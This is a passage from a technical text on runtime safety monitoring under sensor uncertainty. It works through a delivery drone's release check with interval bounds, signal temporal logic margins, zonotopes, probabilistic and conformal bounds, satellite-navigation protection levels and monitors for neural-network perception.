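A check that rejects data therefore needs a way to accept them again. A well-designed Kalman filter has one built in. While it rejects measurements, the uncertainty $P$ of its prediction grows, and so does the limit on the residual. If the drone's vertical speed is uncertain by 0.5 m/s, the filter will accept the laser's 1.5 m step after about 0.9 seconds. But if the designer sets the model's uncertainty too low, the limit grows too slowly to help.

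Readmitting a rejected laser is also risky, because a broken one that keeps repeating the same wrong height will be readmitted too. Time alone cannot distinguish a broken laser from a real step in the ground, so the software should look for evidence that does not depend on the disputed estimate. HAKUTO-R had such evidence, since an estimated altitude of zero is hard to reconcile with a lander that is still descending. For the drone, a terrain map or a downward-facing camera could confirm the step. Until it has confirmation, the drone should treat its height as unknown and keep hold of the package.

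## Checking a condition when the state is known only approximately

Even when the drone's laser and barometer are working properly and agree, they leave its height uncertain by a few tenths of a metre, and the 3 m limit may lie within that range. A check can either work out every state that the readings allow and require all of them to satisfy the condition, or calculate the probability that the condition holds.

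### Sets of possible states

The method with guaranteed bounds replaces each reading with the set of heights that could have produced it. A laser reading of 2.4 m, off by at most 0.3 m, allows heights from 2.1 to 2.7 m. A barometer reading of 1.2 m, off by at most 1.5 m, allows −0.3 to 2.7 m. If both bounds hold, the true height lies in both sets, so it is between 2.1 and 2.7 m. Every height in that range is within the permitted band, so the check passes for this instant.

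Now suppose the laser reads 2.8 m and the barometer 2.6 m. The laser reading is consistent with heights from 2.5 to 3.1 m and the barometer reading with heights from 1.1 to 4.1 m, so the overlap is 2.5 to 3.1 m. Because some of those heights are above 3 m, the verdict is inconclusive and the drone keeps its package. If the barometer had still read 1.2 m, the check would have passed.

| Heights left after the overlap | Verdict |
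|---|---|
| All inside the band | satisfied |
| All outside the band | violated |
| Some inside, some outside | inconclusive |
| None at all | no verdict, because at least one error bound is wrong |

The case in the last row is easy to get wrong in code. If the laser reads 2.4 m and the barometer reads 4.5 m, no height fits both. A program that searches the heights that fit both readings for an unsafe one, and releases the package if it finds none, will release it here. The program has to check first that at least one height fits both readings.

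Taking the overlap also assumes that every sensor is within its bound. With three sensors, a designer can instead keep every height that at least two of them allow, which still includes the true height if at most one sensor is faulty. Suppose the laser allows 2.1 to 2.7 m, a radar altimeter 2.3 to 2.9 m and the barometer 0.7 to 3.7 m. Heights from 2.1 to 2.9 m appear in at least two sets, so the check passes even allowing for one faulty sensor. With only two sensors, tolerating a faulty one means keeping every height that either allows. If one of the two is the barometer, its wide range makes nearly every verdict inconclusive.

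Earlier readings also help narrow the range of possible heights if the drone's speed has a known limit. If the drone was between 2.1 and 2.7 m high a tenth of a second ago and moves at no more than 2 m/s, it is now between 1.9 and 2.9 m high. A new laser reading of 2.8 m puts it between 2.5 and 3.1 m. The two ranges overlap from 2.5 to 2.9 m, so the check passes, although the new reading alone was inconclusive.

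*Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (Visconti, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) builds a temporal logic on such intervals. Each comparison gets the value 1 if it holds for every value in the interval, −1 if it fails for every value and 0 otherwise. "And" takes the lowest value of its parts and "or" the highest. The case study is air pollution in Lombardy, where more than 80 stations report nitrogen dioxide every hour and some values arrive late. A late value only narrows an interval, so the monitor can accept readings in any order.

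If the intervals contain the true values, this scheme never gives a wrong definite verdict, but it can be inconclusive even when the intervals are enough to decide the condition. For example, the condition "the drone is at or below 3 m, or it is above 3 m" is true at every height. For an interval of 2.5 to 3.1 m, however, both halves get the value 0 (inconclusive), and so does the whole condition. Larger specifications can contain the same pattern in a less obvious form.

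### When the margin is large enough

For a signal temporal logic formula, an engineer can often skip the sets and use the margin, the number that measures how far a trace is from changing the verdict. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, prove that a small error in a signal cannot change its margin by much. For two signals $x$ and $y$,

$$|\rho(x) - \rho(y)| \le L \cdot \max_t |x(t) - y(t)|,$$

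where $L$ is a constant that depends on the comparisons in the formula. For the comparison $h \le 3$, the margin is $3 - h$, which changes exactly as much as $h$ does, so $L$ is 1. If the formula first converted the height to feet, $L$ would be 3.28.

The proof builds up the formula piece by piece:

1. Each comparison satisfies the inequality by assumption.
2. "Not" flips the sign of the margin, which leaves the size of the difference unchanged.
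3. "And" takes the smaller of two margins. If neither margin moves by more than some amount, the smaller of the two can't either. The same goes for "or", which takes the larger.
4. The temporal operators take the smallest or largest margin over a period of time, so the argument for "and" and "or" covers them as well.

The laser's readings differ from the true height by at most 0.3 m, so the true margin is within 0.3 m of the measured margin. If the measured margin is more than 0.3 m, the true height satisfies the formula, and if it is below −0.3 m, the true height violates the formula. Otherwise, this test is inconclusive.

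The drone's condition also covers the moments between readings. At the speed limit of 2 m/s, the drone's height can differ by up to 0.1 m from its height at the nearest reading, so the required margin is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 m. All eleven laser readings from the last second must therefore be between 0.4 and 2.6 m. This assumes that the package drops at the moment of the last reading. For every tenth of a second of delay, the drone could climb another 0.2 m.

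The margin test is safe but can be stricter than necessary. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) defines the ideal margin as the distance from the signal to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict. According to *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013), computing that distance is not feasible, so the margin is usually computed with a step-by-step formula that may give a smaller number. For example, the condition that is true at every height has a computed margin of zero at exactly 3 m, although no error could make it false.

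### Errors that several readings share

An interval around each reading ignores the fact that part of the error is the same every time. The ISO 5725 standard separates a fixed offset from errors that vary between measurements. For the drone, suppose the laser's error of up to 0.3 m consists of a constant bias of up to 0.2 m and noise of up to 0.1 m that changes with every reading.

Suppose the laser reads 2.4 m and then 2.1 m, and the monitor has to determine how far the drone has descended. With intervals, the first height is between 2.1 and 2.7 m and the second between 1.8 and 2.4 m. Subtracting them gives a descent of −0.3 to 0.9 m, so the drone may even have climbed. But a laser that reads 0.2 m too high on the first reading also reads 0.2 m too high on the second. To use this, write each unknown error as a symbol between −1 and 1:

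$$h_1 = 2.4 + 0.2\,\beta + 0.1\,\varepsilon_1, \qquad h_2 = 2.1 + 0.2\,\beta + 0.1\,\varepsilon_2.$$

The bias $\beta$ appears in both heights and cancels when the monitor subtracts them:

$$h_1 - h_2 = 0.3 + 0.1\,\varepsilon_1 - 0.1\,\varepsilon_2.$$

The descent is therefore between 0.1 and 0.5 m, and the drone has certainly descended.

The set of all pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ that these equations allow is a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of arrows called generators, one for each symbol. Every point in it is the centre plus each arrow multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. Here the centre is (2.4, 2.1), and the arrows are (0.2, 0.2) for the bias and (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) for the noise. They produce a hexagon stretched along the diagonal. The interval method uses the surrounding square, which has almost twice the area. The two extra corners contain the impossible cases in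 which the bias changed sign between readings.

For a single height, the zonotope gives the same 0.3 m as the interval. It helps only when a condition uses a quantity computed from several readings, such as a speed, a sum or a distance travelled.

It can also reveal a violation that no single reading proves. Suppose the drone must stay between 2.0 and 3.0 m while it takes a photograph, and the laser reads 3.2 m at one moment and 1.8 m at another. Either reading alone could come from a permitted height. If the first did, the laser read at least 0.2 m too high. Noise can explain only 0.1 m of that, so the bias must be at least +0.1 m. By the same reasoning, the second reading requires a bias of −0.1 m or lower. No constant bias meets both requirements, so the drone broke the rule at at least one of the two moments, although nobody can tell which.

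*A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) describes an exact monitor based on this reasoning. The monitor encodes the readings, the error limits and the formula as one system of equations and inequalities. A solver then checks whether any signal consistent with the readings and error limits satisfies the formula, and whether any such signal violates it. If only one kind of signal exists, the verdict is definite. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but a five-step example took 9.4 milliseconds to solve.

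For the drone's release, tracking the shared bias without a motion model or another sensor can turn an inconclusive verdict into "violated", but never into "satisfied". The drone is certain to have been "in the band for the whole second" only if its height is certain to be in the band at each moment, and knowing that the bias is shared does not narrow the range of possible heights at any moment.

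### RLola and the growing list of errors

RLola extends the stream language Lola with symbols of this kind. The drone's laser could look like this:

```
input laser: Float
constant bias: Variable      // one unknown value for the whole flight
output noise: Variable       // a new unknown value at each reading
output height := laser + 0.2 * bias + 0.1 * noise
output drop := height.offset(by: -1, or: height) - height
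trigger height >_{0} 3.0 "May be above 3 m"
```

The number in the trigger affects safety because it sets what share of the possible range must lie beyond the limit before the monitor reports a violation. If it is 0, the monitor reports a violation as soon as any possible height is above 3 m. If it is 0.5, the monitor reports nothing for a range of 2.5 to 3.1 m, because only a sixth of that range is above the limit. This share is not the probability of a violation, since some heights in the range may be more likely than others.

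Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* that their method is sound for any setting up to 0.5. By their definition, a sound monitor reports everything that an exact calculation with the same setting would report, but not necessarily every real crossing. For a safety precondition, the setting has to be 0.

If a robot calculates its position by adding up measured movements, every measurement adds a new noise symbol to the total, so the monitor needs more memory the longer the robot runs. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can sometimes merge symbols without losing precision. If two independent symbols both have a factor of 5 and appear nowhere else, one symbol with a factor of 10 covers exactly the same range. This works for the paper's warehouse robot,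 which moves on rails in eight fixed directions.

The same paper describes an exact analysis for use after a run, when all the data are available. In one example, the live monitor raises no alarm because it checks each moment separately and requires 65% of the range to be out of bounds. The later analysis finds that the reading at one point requires a positive calibration error and the reading at another rules it out, as in the photograph example. A log can therefore contain proof of a violation that the live monitor missed, so it is worth re-examining flight data even when no alarm went off.

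When a robot can move in any direction, exact merging no longer works, so the monitor has to replace its zonotope with a simpler one that contains it. In *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, Finkbeiner and colleagues compared six ways of doing this on simulated robot paths. The simplest, which draws a box around the zonotope, had a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, and the best had 2.5%. Every method took less than 100 microseconds per reading.

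They also tested the tool on 5,500 recorded events from a car's emissions test, with artificial noise of up to 20%. The largest source of uncertainty in that test appeared to be the program's own "if" statements. When a condition such as "speed above 60" is uncertain, the monitor has to allow for both branches, and the range of results can widen suddenly. Safety checks should therefore avoid branching on noisy values where a plain formula will do.

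### Choosing the simplification as the system runs

*Predictive Zonotope Reduction* describes a monitor that chooses among four methods of simplifying a zonotope each time it exceeds a size limit, because the best method depends on the zonotope's current shape. The monitor tries sequences of methods on predicted future readings, picks the sequence that leaves the tightest set, applies the first method in it, and then repeats the search. Because the search is slow, the paper also presents small neural networks trained to imitate the monitor's choices.

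They tested this on a simulated robot arm with five joints that had to stay out of a forbidden region. The monitor ran ten times a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small cheap computer. Over 20 random movements, with the size limit at 150, the results were:

| How the monitor simplifies | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Best single method throughout | 29.68% |
| Best method for the current step only | 1.96% |
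| Search over predicted readings | 1.78% |
| One neural network | 5.08% |
| Three neural networks, with a short search when they disagree | 1.79% |

Most of the improvement comes from switching between methods, and looking ahead adds little. One method had a rate of 39.7% on its own, yet the search chose it about 85% of the time. The team suspects that occasionally using the other methods gives the zonotope a shape on which this one works well.

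These rates measure only the false alarms that the simplification adds. They are measured against a monitor that never simplifies its zonotope, and that monitor can also raise false alarms because the sensors are imprecise. An engineer therefore can't read 1.78% as the share of safe moments at which a real arm would stop.

The monitor missed no violations in about 700,000 events, and its design guarantees this as long as the sensor errors stay within their limits. The exact zonotope then contains the true state, and so does the simplified one, because each simplification only adds states. If the arm is in the forbidden region, at least one state in the simplified zonotope is too, and the monitor raises an alarm. A neural network can safely choose the simplification because all four of its options enlarge the set, so a bad choice leads to false alarms, not missed violations.

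The guarantee holds only while sensor errors stay within their limits. If a sensor's error is far outside its limit, using a tighter zonotope only narrows the set around the wrong state.

### Monitors with a proof about the physical system

For a package release, it is enough to know that the height has been safe up to now. For a moving vehicle, checking only up to the present often reveals a danger too late to avoid it. For example, if a car is 30 cm from the one in front and closing at speed, no program can prevent the collision, even though it has not happened yet.

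Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, therefore connect the monitor to a proof about the system's future behavior. A hybrid system combines software decisions with continuous motion. Before the system runs, an engineer uses a theorem prover to show that a model of it stays safe in every run. While the system runs, the monitor checks whether the measurements fit the model. If they do, the proof applies to the real system; otherwise, a fallback takes over. For the car, this turns "keep at least one foot away" into a condition on speed and stopping distance that fails while there is still time to brake.

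Because the true state is hidden, the monitor checks whether, according to the model, any true value within the error bound of the last measurement could have led to a value within the error bound of the new one. For the drone's laser, this is the rate-of-change check, which allows successive readings to differ by at most 0.8 m.

The theorem for this pairwise check requires the sensors to stay within their error bound. It also requires the controller to choose actions that are safe for every true value the bound allows, not just for the measured value. Finally, the system must start in a state where all those values are safe. If these conditions hold and the check passes, the next state is safe too.

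A pairwise check can miss slow drift. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft assumes that another aircraft flies at constant speed and measures that speed to within 0.1. If the measurements are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, each consecutive pair differs by only 0.1 and passes the check, because two correct measurements of a constant speed can differ by up to 0.2. Their improved monitor keeps the range of speeds that fits all the measurements so far. The first measurement allows 0.4 to 0.6, and the first three together allow only 0.6. The fourth allows 0.7 to 0.9, so no constant speed fits all four and the monitor raises an alarm.

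This works so well because the model does not allow the speed to change. If a drone may move 0.2 m between readings, a laser drift of 0.01 m per reading looks just like a slow climb. A monitor can detect drift only to the extent that the model rules out real movement of the same kind. If the monitor could also read the motor commands, the model could rule out much more movement.

A system can deviate from the model and still pass the check. In simulations of a water tank with a noisy level sensor, 6% of the steps without an alarm were deviations. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees safety rather than detection of every deviation, but it makes the controller's safety margin essential. Mitsch and Platzer also assume that other software has already removed sensor faults and outliers, so their proof would not have covered the readings at Pendleton.

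### Turning readings into a probability

Under the drone's alternative error model, every height remains possible whatever the readings are, but the check can still calculate the probability that the drone is too high.

To combine two independent readings, the software weights each by one divided by its variance. The laser's standard deviation of 0.1 m gives a weight of 100, and the barometer's 0.5 m gives a weight of 4. The combined estimate and its standard deviation are

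$$\hat{h} = \frac{100\,h_{\text{laser}} + 4\,h_{\text{baro}}}{104}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{104}} \approx 0.098 \text{ m}.$$

If both sensors read 2.8 m, the 3 m limit is 0.2 m away, or 2.04 standard deviations, and the chance that the drone is above it is about 2%. With the laser alone, the chance would be 2.3%, so the barometer adds almost nothing here.

The designer then chooses the largest acceptable chance, and that determines the highest estimate that passes:

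| Acceptable chance of being above 3 m | Highest estimate that passes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.80 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.70 m |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.53 m |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.41 m |

The drone has to fly just 0.29 m lower to get from one in a thousand to one in a billion, provided the normal distribution is right for errors six standard deviations from the mean. A few thousand test readings cannot confirm that. If the beam hits a hedge on one release in 10,000, for example, the last two rows of the table are of very little use.

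The 2% figure also depends on the assumption that every height was equally likely before the readings. If the autopilot instead always hovers at either 2.5 m or 3.1 m, each half of the time, an estimate of 2.8 m is equally far from both, so the chance that the drone is too high is 50%. To calculate the probability correctly, a designer needs data on the heights at which drones request a release, as well as data on the sensors.

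### Per reading, per release and per hour

A probability of 2% for one moment does not give the probability for a whole second. Suppose both sensors read 2.8 m ten times in a row. The chance that the drone was above 3 m at one or more of those ten moments depends on what else the designer assumes:

| Assumption | Chance of being above 3 m at some reading |
|---|---|
| The height is constant and the errors are independent | 6 in 100 billion |
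| The height is constant and so are the errors | 2% |
| The height can change freely and the errors are independent | 19% |

In the first row, averaging ten readings reduces the error. In the second, the ten readings carry no more information than one. In the third, each reading adds another chance of error. If the designer does not know how the errors depend on one another, adding the ten probabilities still gives a valid upper limit of 21%.

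Repeated attempts also raise the risk. Suppose a drone hovers at 3.2 m and releases its package as soon as one pair of readings gives an estimate of 2.8 m or less. If the errors are independent, this happens for about 1 pair in 44,000. But the drone takes ten pairs a second, so the chance of a wrong release is 1.3% after a minute and about 55% after an hour. The designers can limit the number of attempts, or make the drone descend after a failed check before it tries again.

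A safety target may also use a different unit from the check. If the chance of an unsafe release is 1 in 100,000 per delivery, a drone that makes five deliveries an hour averages one unsafe release every 20,000 flight hours. A fleet that makes 2,000 deliveries a day averages one every 50 days. All three figures describe the same check, so a reviewer should ask which unit the target uses.

### Hidden Markov models

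The calculation so far treats height as a single unknown number. Often the monitor also has to allow for a state that changes in jumps, such as a sensor that breaks. A hidden Markov model describes this with a list of possible states, the probability of moving from each state to each other one in a single step, and the probability of each observation in each state. The standard method for tracking the state, the forward algorithm, updates the belief $b$ after every observation $z$:

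$$b_{\text{new}}(s') \ \propto\ \Pr(z \mid s') \sum_{s} \Pr(s' \mid s)\, b(s).$$

The sum predicts the next state, the factor in front of it accounts for the observation, and the sign $\propto$ means that the software then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the laser is already stuck, that a healthy laser exactly repeats its last reading 5% of the time, and that a stuck one always does. Each repeat multiplies the odds of a stuck laser by 20, so the probability is 44% after three repeats and 94% after four. A single changed reading brings it back to zero. The monitor could refuse a release whenever the probability is above some limit, even if all the heights look perfect.

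Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, use related reasoning for lost messages. Their example is a Mars rover that gets a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover operates on its own, 90% of the messages are routine pings, 5% are orders to go at full speed, 3% are orders to stop and 2% are orders to go slowly. If a message is lost, the rover can assign these probabilities to the four states it may now be expected to be in. If the next message is a ping, the rover can conclude that it is still expected to operate on its own, because Earth sends pings only to a rover in that state.

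To check a condition about time, the monitor has to track the state of the formula, such as the number of safe readings in a row, together with the state of the system. Ancona and colleagues describe an early method of this kind by Stoller and others, which estimated the probability that a program satisfied a temporal formula when the monitor had only samples of the program's behaviour.

The weakness of this method is that it depends on accurate probabilities. If a healthy laser repeats its reading 50% of the time in a steady hover, rather than the assumed 5%, four repeats raise the probability of a fault to only 0.16%. A designer who estimated the 5% from bumpy flights would ground healthy drones in calm weather.

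### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives an error bound without assuming any particular distribution. It needs past cases with known true answers. Suppose a team makes 199 test deliveries and measures the drone's true height with surveying equipment. For each delivery, they record how much the true height exceeded the estimate at the release request. They sort the 199 numbers and take the second largest, say 0.35 m. On the next delivery, there is then at least a 99% chance that the true height will exceed the estimate by no more than 0.35 m.

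In general, for $n$ past errors and an acceptable failure probability $\alpha$, the bound is the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad \Pr(\text{new error} \le k\text{-th smallest}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. For $n = 199$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, $k$ is 198.

The only assumption is that the past errors and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 200 values is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank, so it is among the 198 smallest with a probability of 198 in 200, or more if there are ties.

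If a drone adds 0.35 m to its estimate and releases only if the result is at most 3 m, its check is much better founded than one that assumes a normal distribution. But the guarantee covers less than it seems to, and the gaps matter for a safety precondition.

A lower failure probability requires many more deliveries. For 1%, the team needs at least 99, because with fewer there is no finite bound. For one in a million, it needs 999,999.

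The 99% figure is also an average over all delivery attempts. If 1% of deliveries take place in heavy rain, the error could exceed the bound on every one of those and the figure would still be correct. The figure also does not apply directly to the releases that the check permits. The chance that an attempt both passes and is unsafe is at most 1%, so if only one attempt in ten passes, up to 10% of releases could be unsafe.

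Exchangeability is easily violated. Readings taken ten times a second on one flight share the same weather and the same barometer error, so the team should count the whole flight as one case. When a software update changes how the lidar behaves, as Bloomberg reported for the MK30, all the earlier test deliveries become an unreliable guide to the next one.

*Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) applies the method to monitors that predict whether a system is about to violate a temporal formula. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses an adaptive version for data that differ from the training data. Adaptive methods widen the bound after an error that exceeds it and narrow it slightly after one that doesn't. This keeps the long-run share of failures near the target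 even when conditions change, but gives no guarantee for any particular action. It also requires the true value to become available soon afterwards, which is possible for a monitor that predicts a car's position one second ahead but usually not for a delivery drone estimating its height.

### Protection levels in satellite navigation

Aviation has used a probabilistic check of this kind for decades. When an aircraft approaches a runway by satellite navigation, the error in its estimated position is unknown. Its receiver calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with a very small probability, and compares it with an alert limit, the largest error allowed for the approach.

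For the vertical direction, the steps are:

1. The receiver assigns a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ to the measured distance to each satellite $i$. It covers errors in the satellite's orbit and clock, delays in the atmosphere and noise in the receiver.
2. From the positions of the satellites in the sky, it calculates how many metres of vertical error one metre of error in each distance would cause. Call this factor $s_i$.
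3. It combines these into a standard deviation for the height and multiplies by a factor that reflects the acceptable risk:

$$\sigma_V = \sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\,\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \text{vertical protection level} = 5.33\,\sigma_V.$$

4. The aircraft may use the position for the approach only if the protection level is below the alert limit.

The factor 5.33 applies to approaches with satellite-based augmentation, such as the American WAAS. A normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations, up or down, about once in ten million.

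The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the alert limits in Annex 10 of its standards. For a basic approach without vertical guidance, the horizontal limit is 556 m. For the first level of approach with vertical guidance, the limits are 40 m horizontally and 50 m vertically. For a Category I approach, which can take the aircraft down to about 60 m above the runway before the pilot has to see it, the vertical limit is between 10 and 35 m. The acceptable risk is one in ten million per hour for the basic approach and two in ten million per approach for the other two.

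If $\sigma_V$ is 4 m, the protection level is 21 m, and the aircraft can fly an approach with a vertical limit of 35 m. If the loss of a few satellites raises $\sigma_V$ to 8 m, the protection level rises to 43 m. The receiver must then reject that approach, even if its position has been accurate to a metre throughout. It can still support an approach with a limit of 50 m.

The drone could do the same with its height. For a risk of one in ten million, its protection level is 5.33 × 0.098 = 0.52 m. At an estimated height of 2.6 m, the limit is 0.4 m away, so the drone must not release. At 2.4 m, the limit is 0.6 m away, so it may release.

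The drone lacks the organisation that supports these numbers in an augmentation system. That system has ground stations at precisely surveyed positions, which continuously compare the satellites' signals with what they should be at those positions. When something is wrong, the operator broadcasts larger values of $\sigma_i$ or a warning not to use a satellite. The values also have to be large enough for the normal distribution to cover the real errors far out in the tails. A delivery company that copies only the formula has much less evidence for its result, even if it uses the same name for it.

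### Choosing between bounds and probabilities

A check with guaranteed bounds can be less strict than a probabilistic one. With the laser alone, the 0.3 m bound permits a release at a reading of 2.7 m. If the laser's errors are normally distributed, the drone is above 3 m about once in 740 times at that reading. The bounded check looks more certain only because it assigns no probability to errors larger than its bound. For a risk of one in ten million, the laser's protection level is 5.33 × 0.1 = 0.53 m, which would require a reading below about 2.47 m.

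Bounds are better when something physical or mechanical enforces them, such as a speed limit in the flight controller or the maximum age of a reading. They also suit errors that persist for an unknown time, because a bound holds however the errors depend on one another. Probabilities are better when a bound that covered every plausible error would be so wide that the system could never act, as with GPS between tall buildings. They are also hard to avoid when a regulator sets a numerical target.

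Many systems should probably use a bound for the constant part of the error and a distribution for the part that varies. Suppose the laser's bias is at most 0.2 m and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 m. For a risk of one in ten million, the drone has to stay 0.36 m below the limit, which is 0.2 m for the bias plus 5.33 × 0.03 = 0.16 m for the noise. If it hovers steadily and averages ten readings, the noise part falls to 0.05 m, but the bias part stays at 0.2 m.

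Whichever method the designers choose, they also need to estimate the probability of failures it doesn't cover, such as an undetected laser fault. If that fault occurs on one release in 100,000, reducing the risk from ordinary noise to one in a billion makes the system almost no safer, and the designers would do better to add a sensor that fails for different reasons.

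## Checks on neural-network perception and on language-model agents

The drone's laser has an error limit of 0.3 m because engineers can test it on a bench and physics explains most of its errors. A neural network that interprets camera images has no such limit. It is a program that learns from labelled example images instead of following hand-written rules. Suppose the delivery rule also requires that nobody is within 2 m of the point directly below the drone, and a neural network uses images from a downward-facing camera to report whether that area is clear.

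The network can be right about 10,000 test images and miss a child in the next one. If the designer assumes that such an error is possible at any moment, the drone never knows, in Moses's sense, that it may release. Ten images from one second show almost the same scene, so a network that misses someone in dark clothes on dark soil will probably do so ten times. A second source to compare with is also hard to find. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, and two networks trained on the same images are likely to miss the same things.

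Most networks attach a score between 0 and 1 to each answer, which looks like the probability that the answer is right. A typical classifier calculates a number $z$ for each possible answer and converts these numbers into scores:

$$p_{\text{clear}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{clear}}}}{e^{z_{\text{clear}}} + e^{z_{\text{person}}}}.$$

If the two numbers are 6 and 2, the score for "clear" is 0.98. The score depends only on the difference between the numbers. The formula doesn't measure whether the image resembles the training images, so an image of a person under an umbrella could also score 0.98 for "clear". Wrong answers from neural networks often get scores this high.

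### A camera that keeps an aircraft on the centreline

A network's errors also depend on the scene, sometimes in ways that bench tests would not reveal. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann examined a network that helps an uncrewed aircraft taxi along a runway. The network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing, and a simple controller steers using these estimates. Their NASA analysis tool ran the whole system in a flight simulator, at about three minutes per run, and concentrated on conditions near the boundary between success and failure.

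The system worked acceptably in the morning and best around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 pm. The designers had trained the network only on images from 9 am. In the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, and the system effectively stopped working. Such a shadow appears in every image of the run, so it can bias the estimates in the same direction each time.

He and Schumann also placed simulated dirt on the lens. Dirt in most positions hardly affected one network, but dirt in a few positions made it fail. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. Their monitor therefore switches to the second network when dirt appears in a position that makes the first one fail.

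The monitor checks a list of temporal-logic rules once a second. Let $c$ be the estimated distance to the right of the centreline, $a$ the estimated angle to the right and $\theta$ a threshold. One rule is

$$\neg\,\mathbf{H}_{[0,10]}\,(c > \theta \,\wedge\, a > 0),$$

which means that the aircraft must not spend 10 seconds near the right edge while pointing further right. Other rules require that the estimates stay within a plausible range, that they neither jump nor freeze, and that the camera image is not too dark, bright or blurred. Another allows the system to run only between 9 am and 2:30 pm, which still includes half an hour of the period in which performance drops.

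Many of these rules rely on the network's estimates. If a shadow makes an aircraft near the right edge appear to be on the centreline, the rule above is still satisfied. The clock, the image-quality measurements and the satellite-navigation speed are better evidence because they don't depend on the network. The rule that chooses between the two networks has the same weakness, because it uses the estimated position to choose. One network is more accurate left of the centreline and the other on the far right. He and Schumann derive many of the thresholds from their simulations but give no detection or false-alarm rates for the finished monitor.

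### What a monitor can watch

| What the monitor watches | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Position, time of day, weather | Use outside the intended conditions | A misleading image within them |
| Properties of the image | Fog, noise, a dirty lens | A rare object in an ordinary-looking image |
| Numbers inside the network | Patterns unlike those of past correct answers | Mistakes with a familiar pattern |
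| Uncertainty of the answer | Ambiguous images | Confident mistakes |
| Successive answers | Flickering and jumps | A mistake that lasts |
| Other sensors | Disagreement | Anything that misleads both |
| Known geometry | Detections of impossible size or position | Objects that the network does not report |

Engineers can estimate uncertainty without relying on the network's confidence score by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, or by running one network several times with random parts switched off. These methods work for ambiguous images, but they help much less with an afternoon shadow if every network was trained only on morning images.

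A thermal camera, for example, could contradict a report of "clear" if it detects something warm on the lawn. On a hot day, though, the lawn may be as warm as a person, so agreement between the two cameras is weak evidence that the lawn is clear.

The closest equivalent to a physical limit on a perception network's output is a geometric check on the size of a detected object. An object of width $s$ at distance $d$ appears $fs/d$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 800$, a person 0.5 m across the shoulders and 2.5 m below the camera appears 160 pixels wide. A detected "person" only 20 pixels wide would be 6 cm across, so either the detection or the measured height is wrong. This check covers only the objects the network reports, but the dangerous error for the drone is failing to report a person. Geometry can reveal a missed object only where a map shows that the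 object must be in view, as with a runway ahead of a landing aircraft.

### Three monitors for vision-based landing

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* sorts monitors into three types by what they check: the operating conditions, whether the input is unlike the training data, and signs of error in what the network produces. It compares one monitor of each type on the task of finding the runway in an image taken during a landing approach. Only the third type must wait until the network has processed the image.

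The team trained a small object-detection network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They first had to discard about 36% of the available training images, because those showed the runway from positions outside the intended approach. They then built three simple monitors:

- The operating-limits monitor rejects an image if the aircraft's position or attitude is outside the normal approach. It uses other sensors for this.
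- The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The internal monitor records the numbers in the network's last layer for correct detections and draws boxes around them. It rejects a detection whose numbers fall outside every box.

The test used 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The team counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The first three columns below are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

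| Monitor | Network wrong, image rejected | Network wrong, image accepted | Network right, image rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal numbers | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

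Together the monitors catch almost half of the errors, but they also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The last column matters most for a precondition, because the system acts only on accepted images. The error rate on those images falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The internal monitor is the most selective of the three. About 38% of the images it rejects are ones the network got wrong, compared with 22% for each of the others.

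The monitors behave very differently when something has damaged the image. The team applied five kinds of damage at three strengths to the same test images. These are three of the fifteen results, again as percentages of all images:

| Damage | Network wrong | Wrong and accepted by the image monitor | Wrong and accepted by the internal monitor | Right but rejected by the image monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
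| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0% | 76.9% | 18.4% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 21.3% | 66.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 32.6% | 13.4% |

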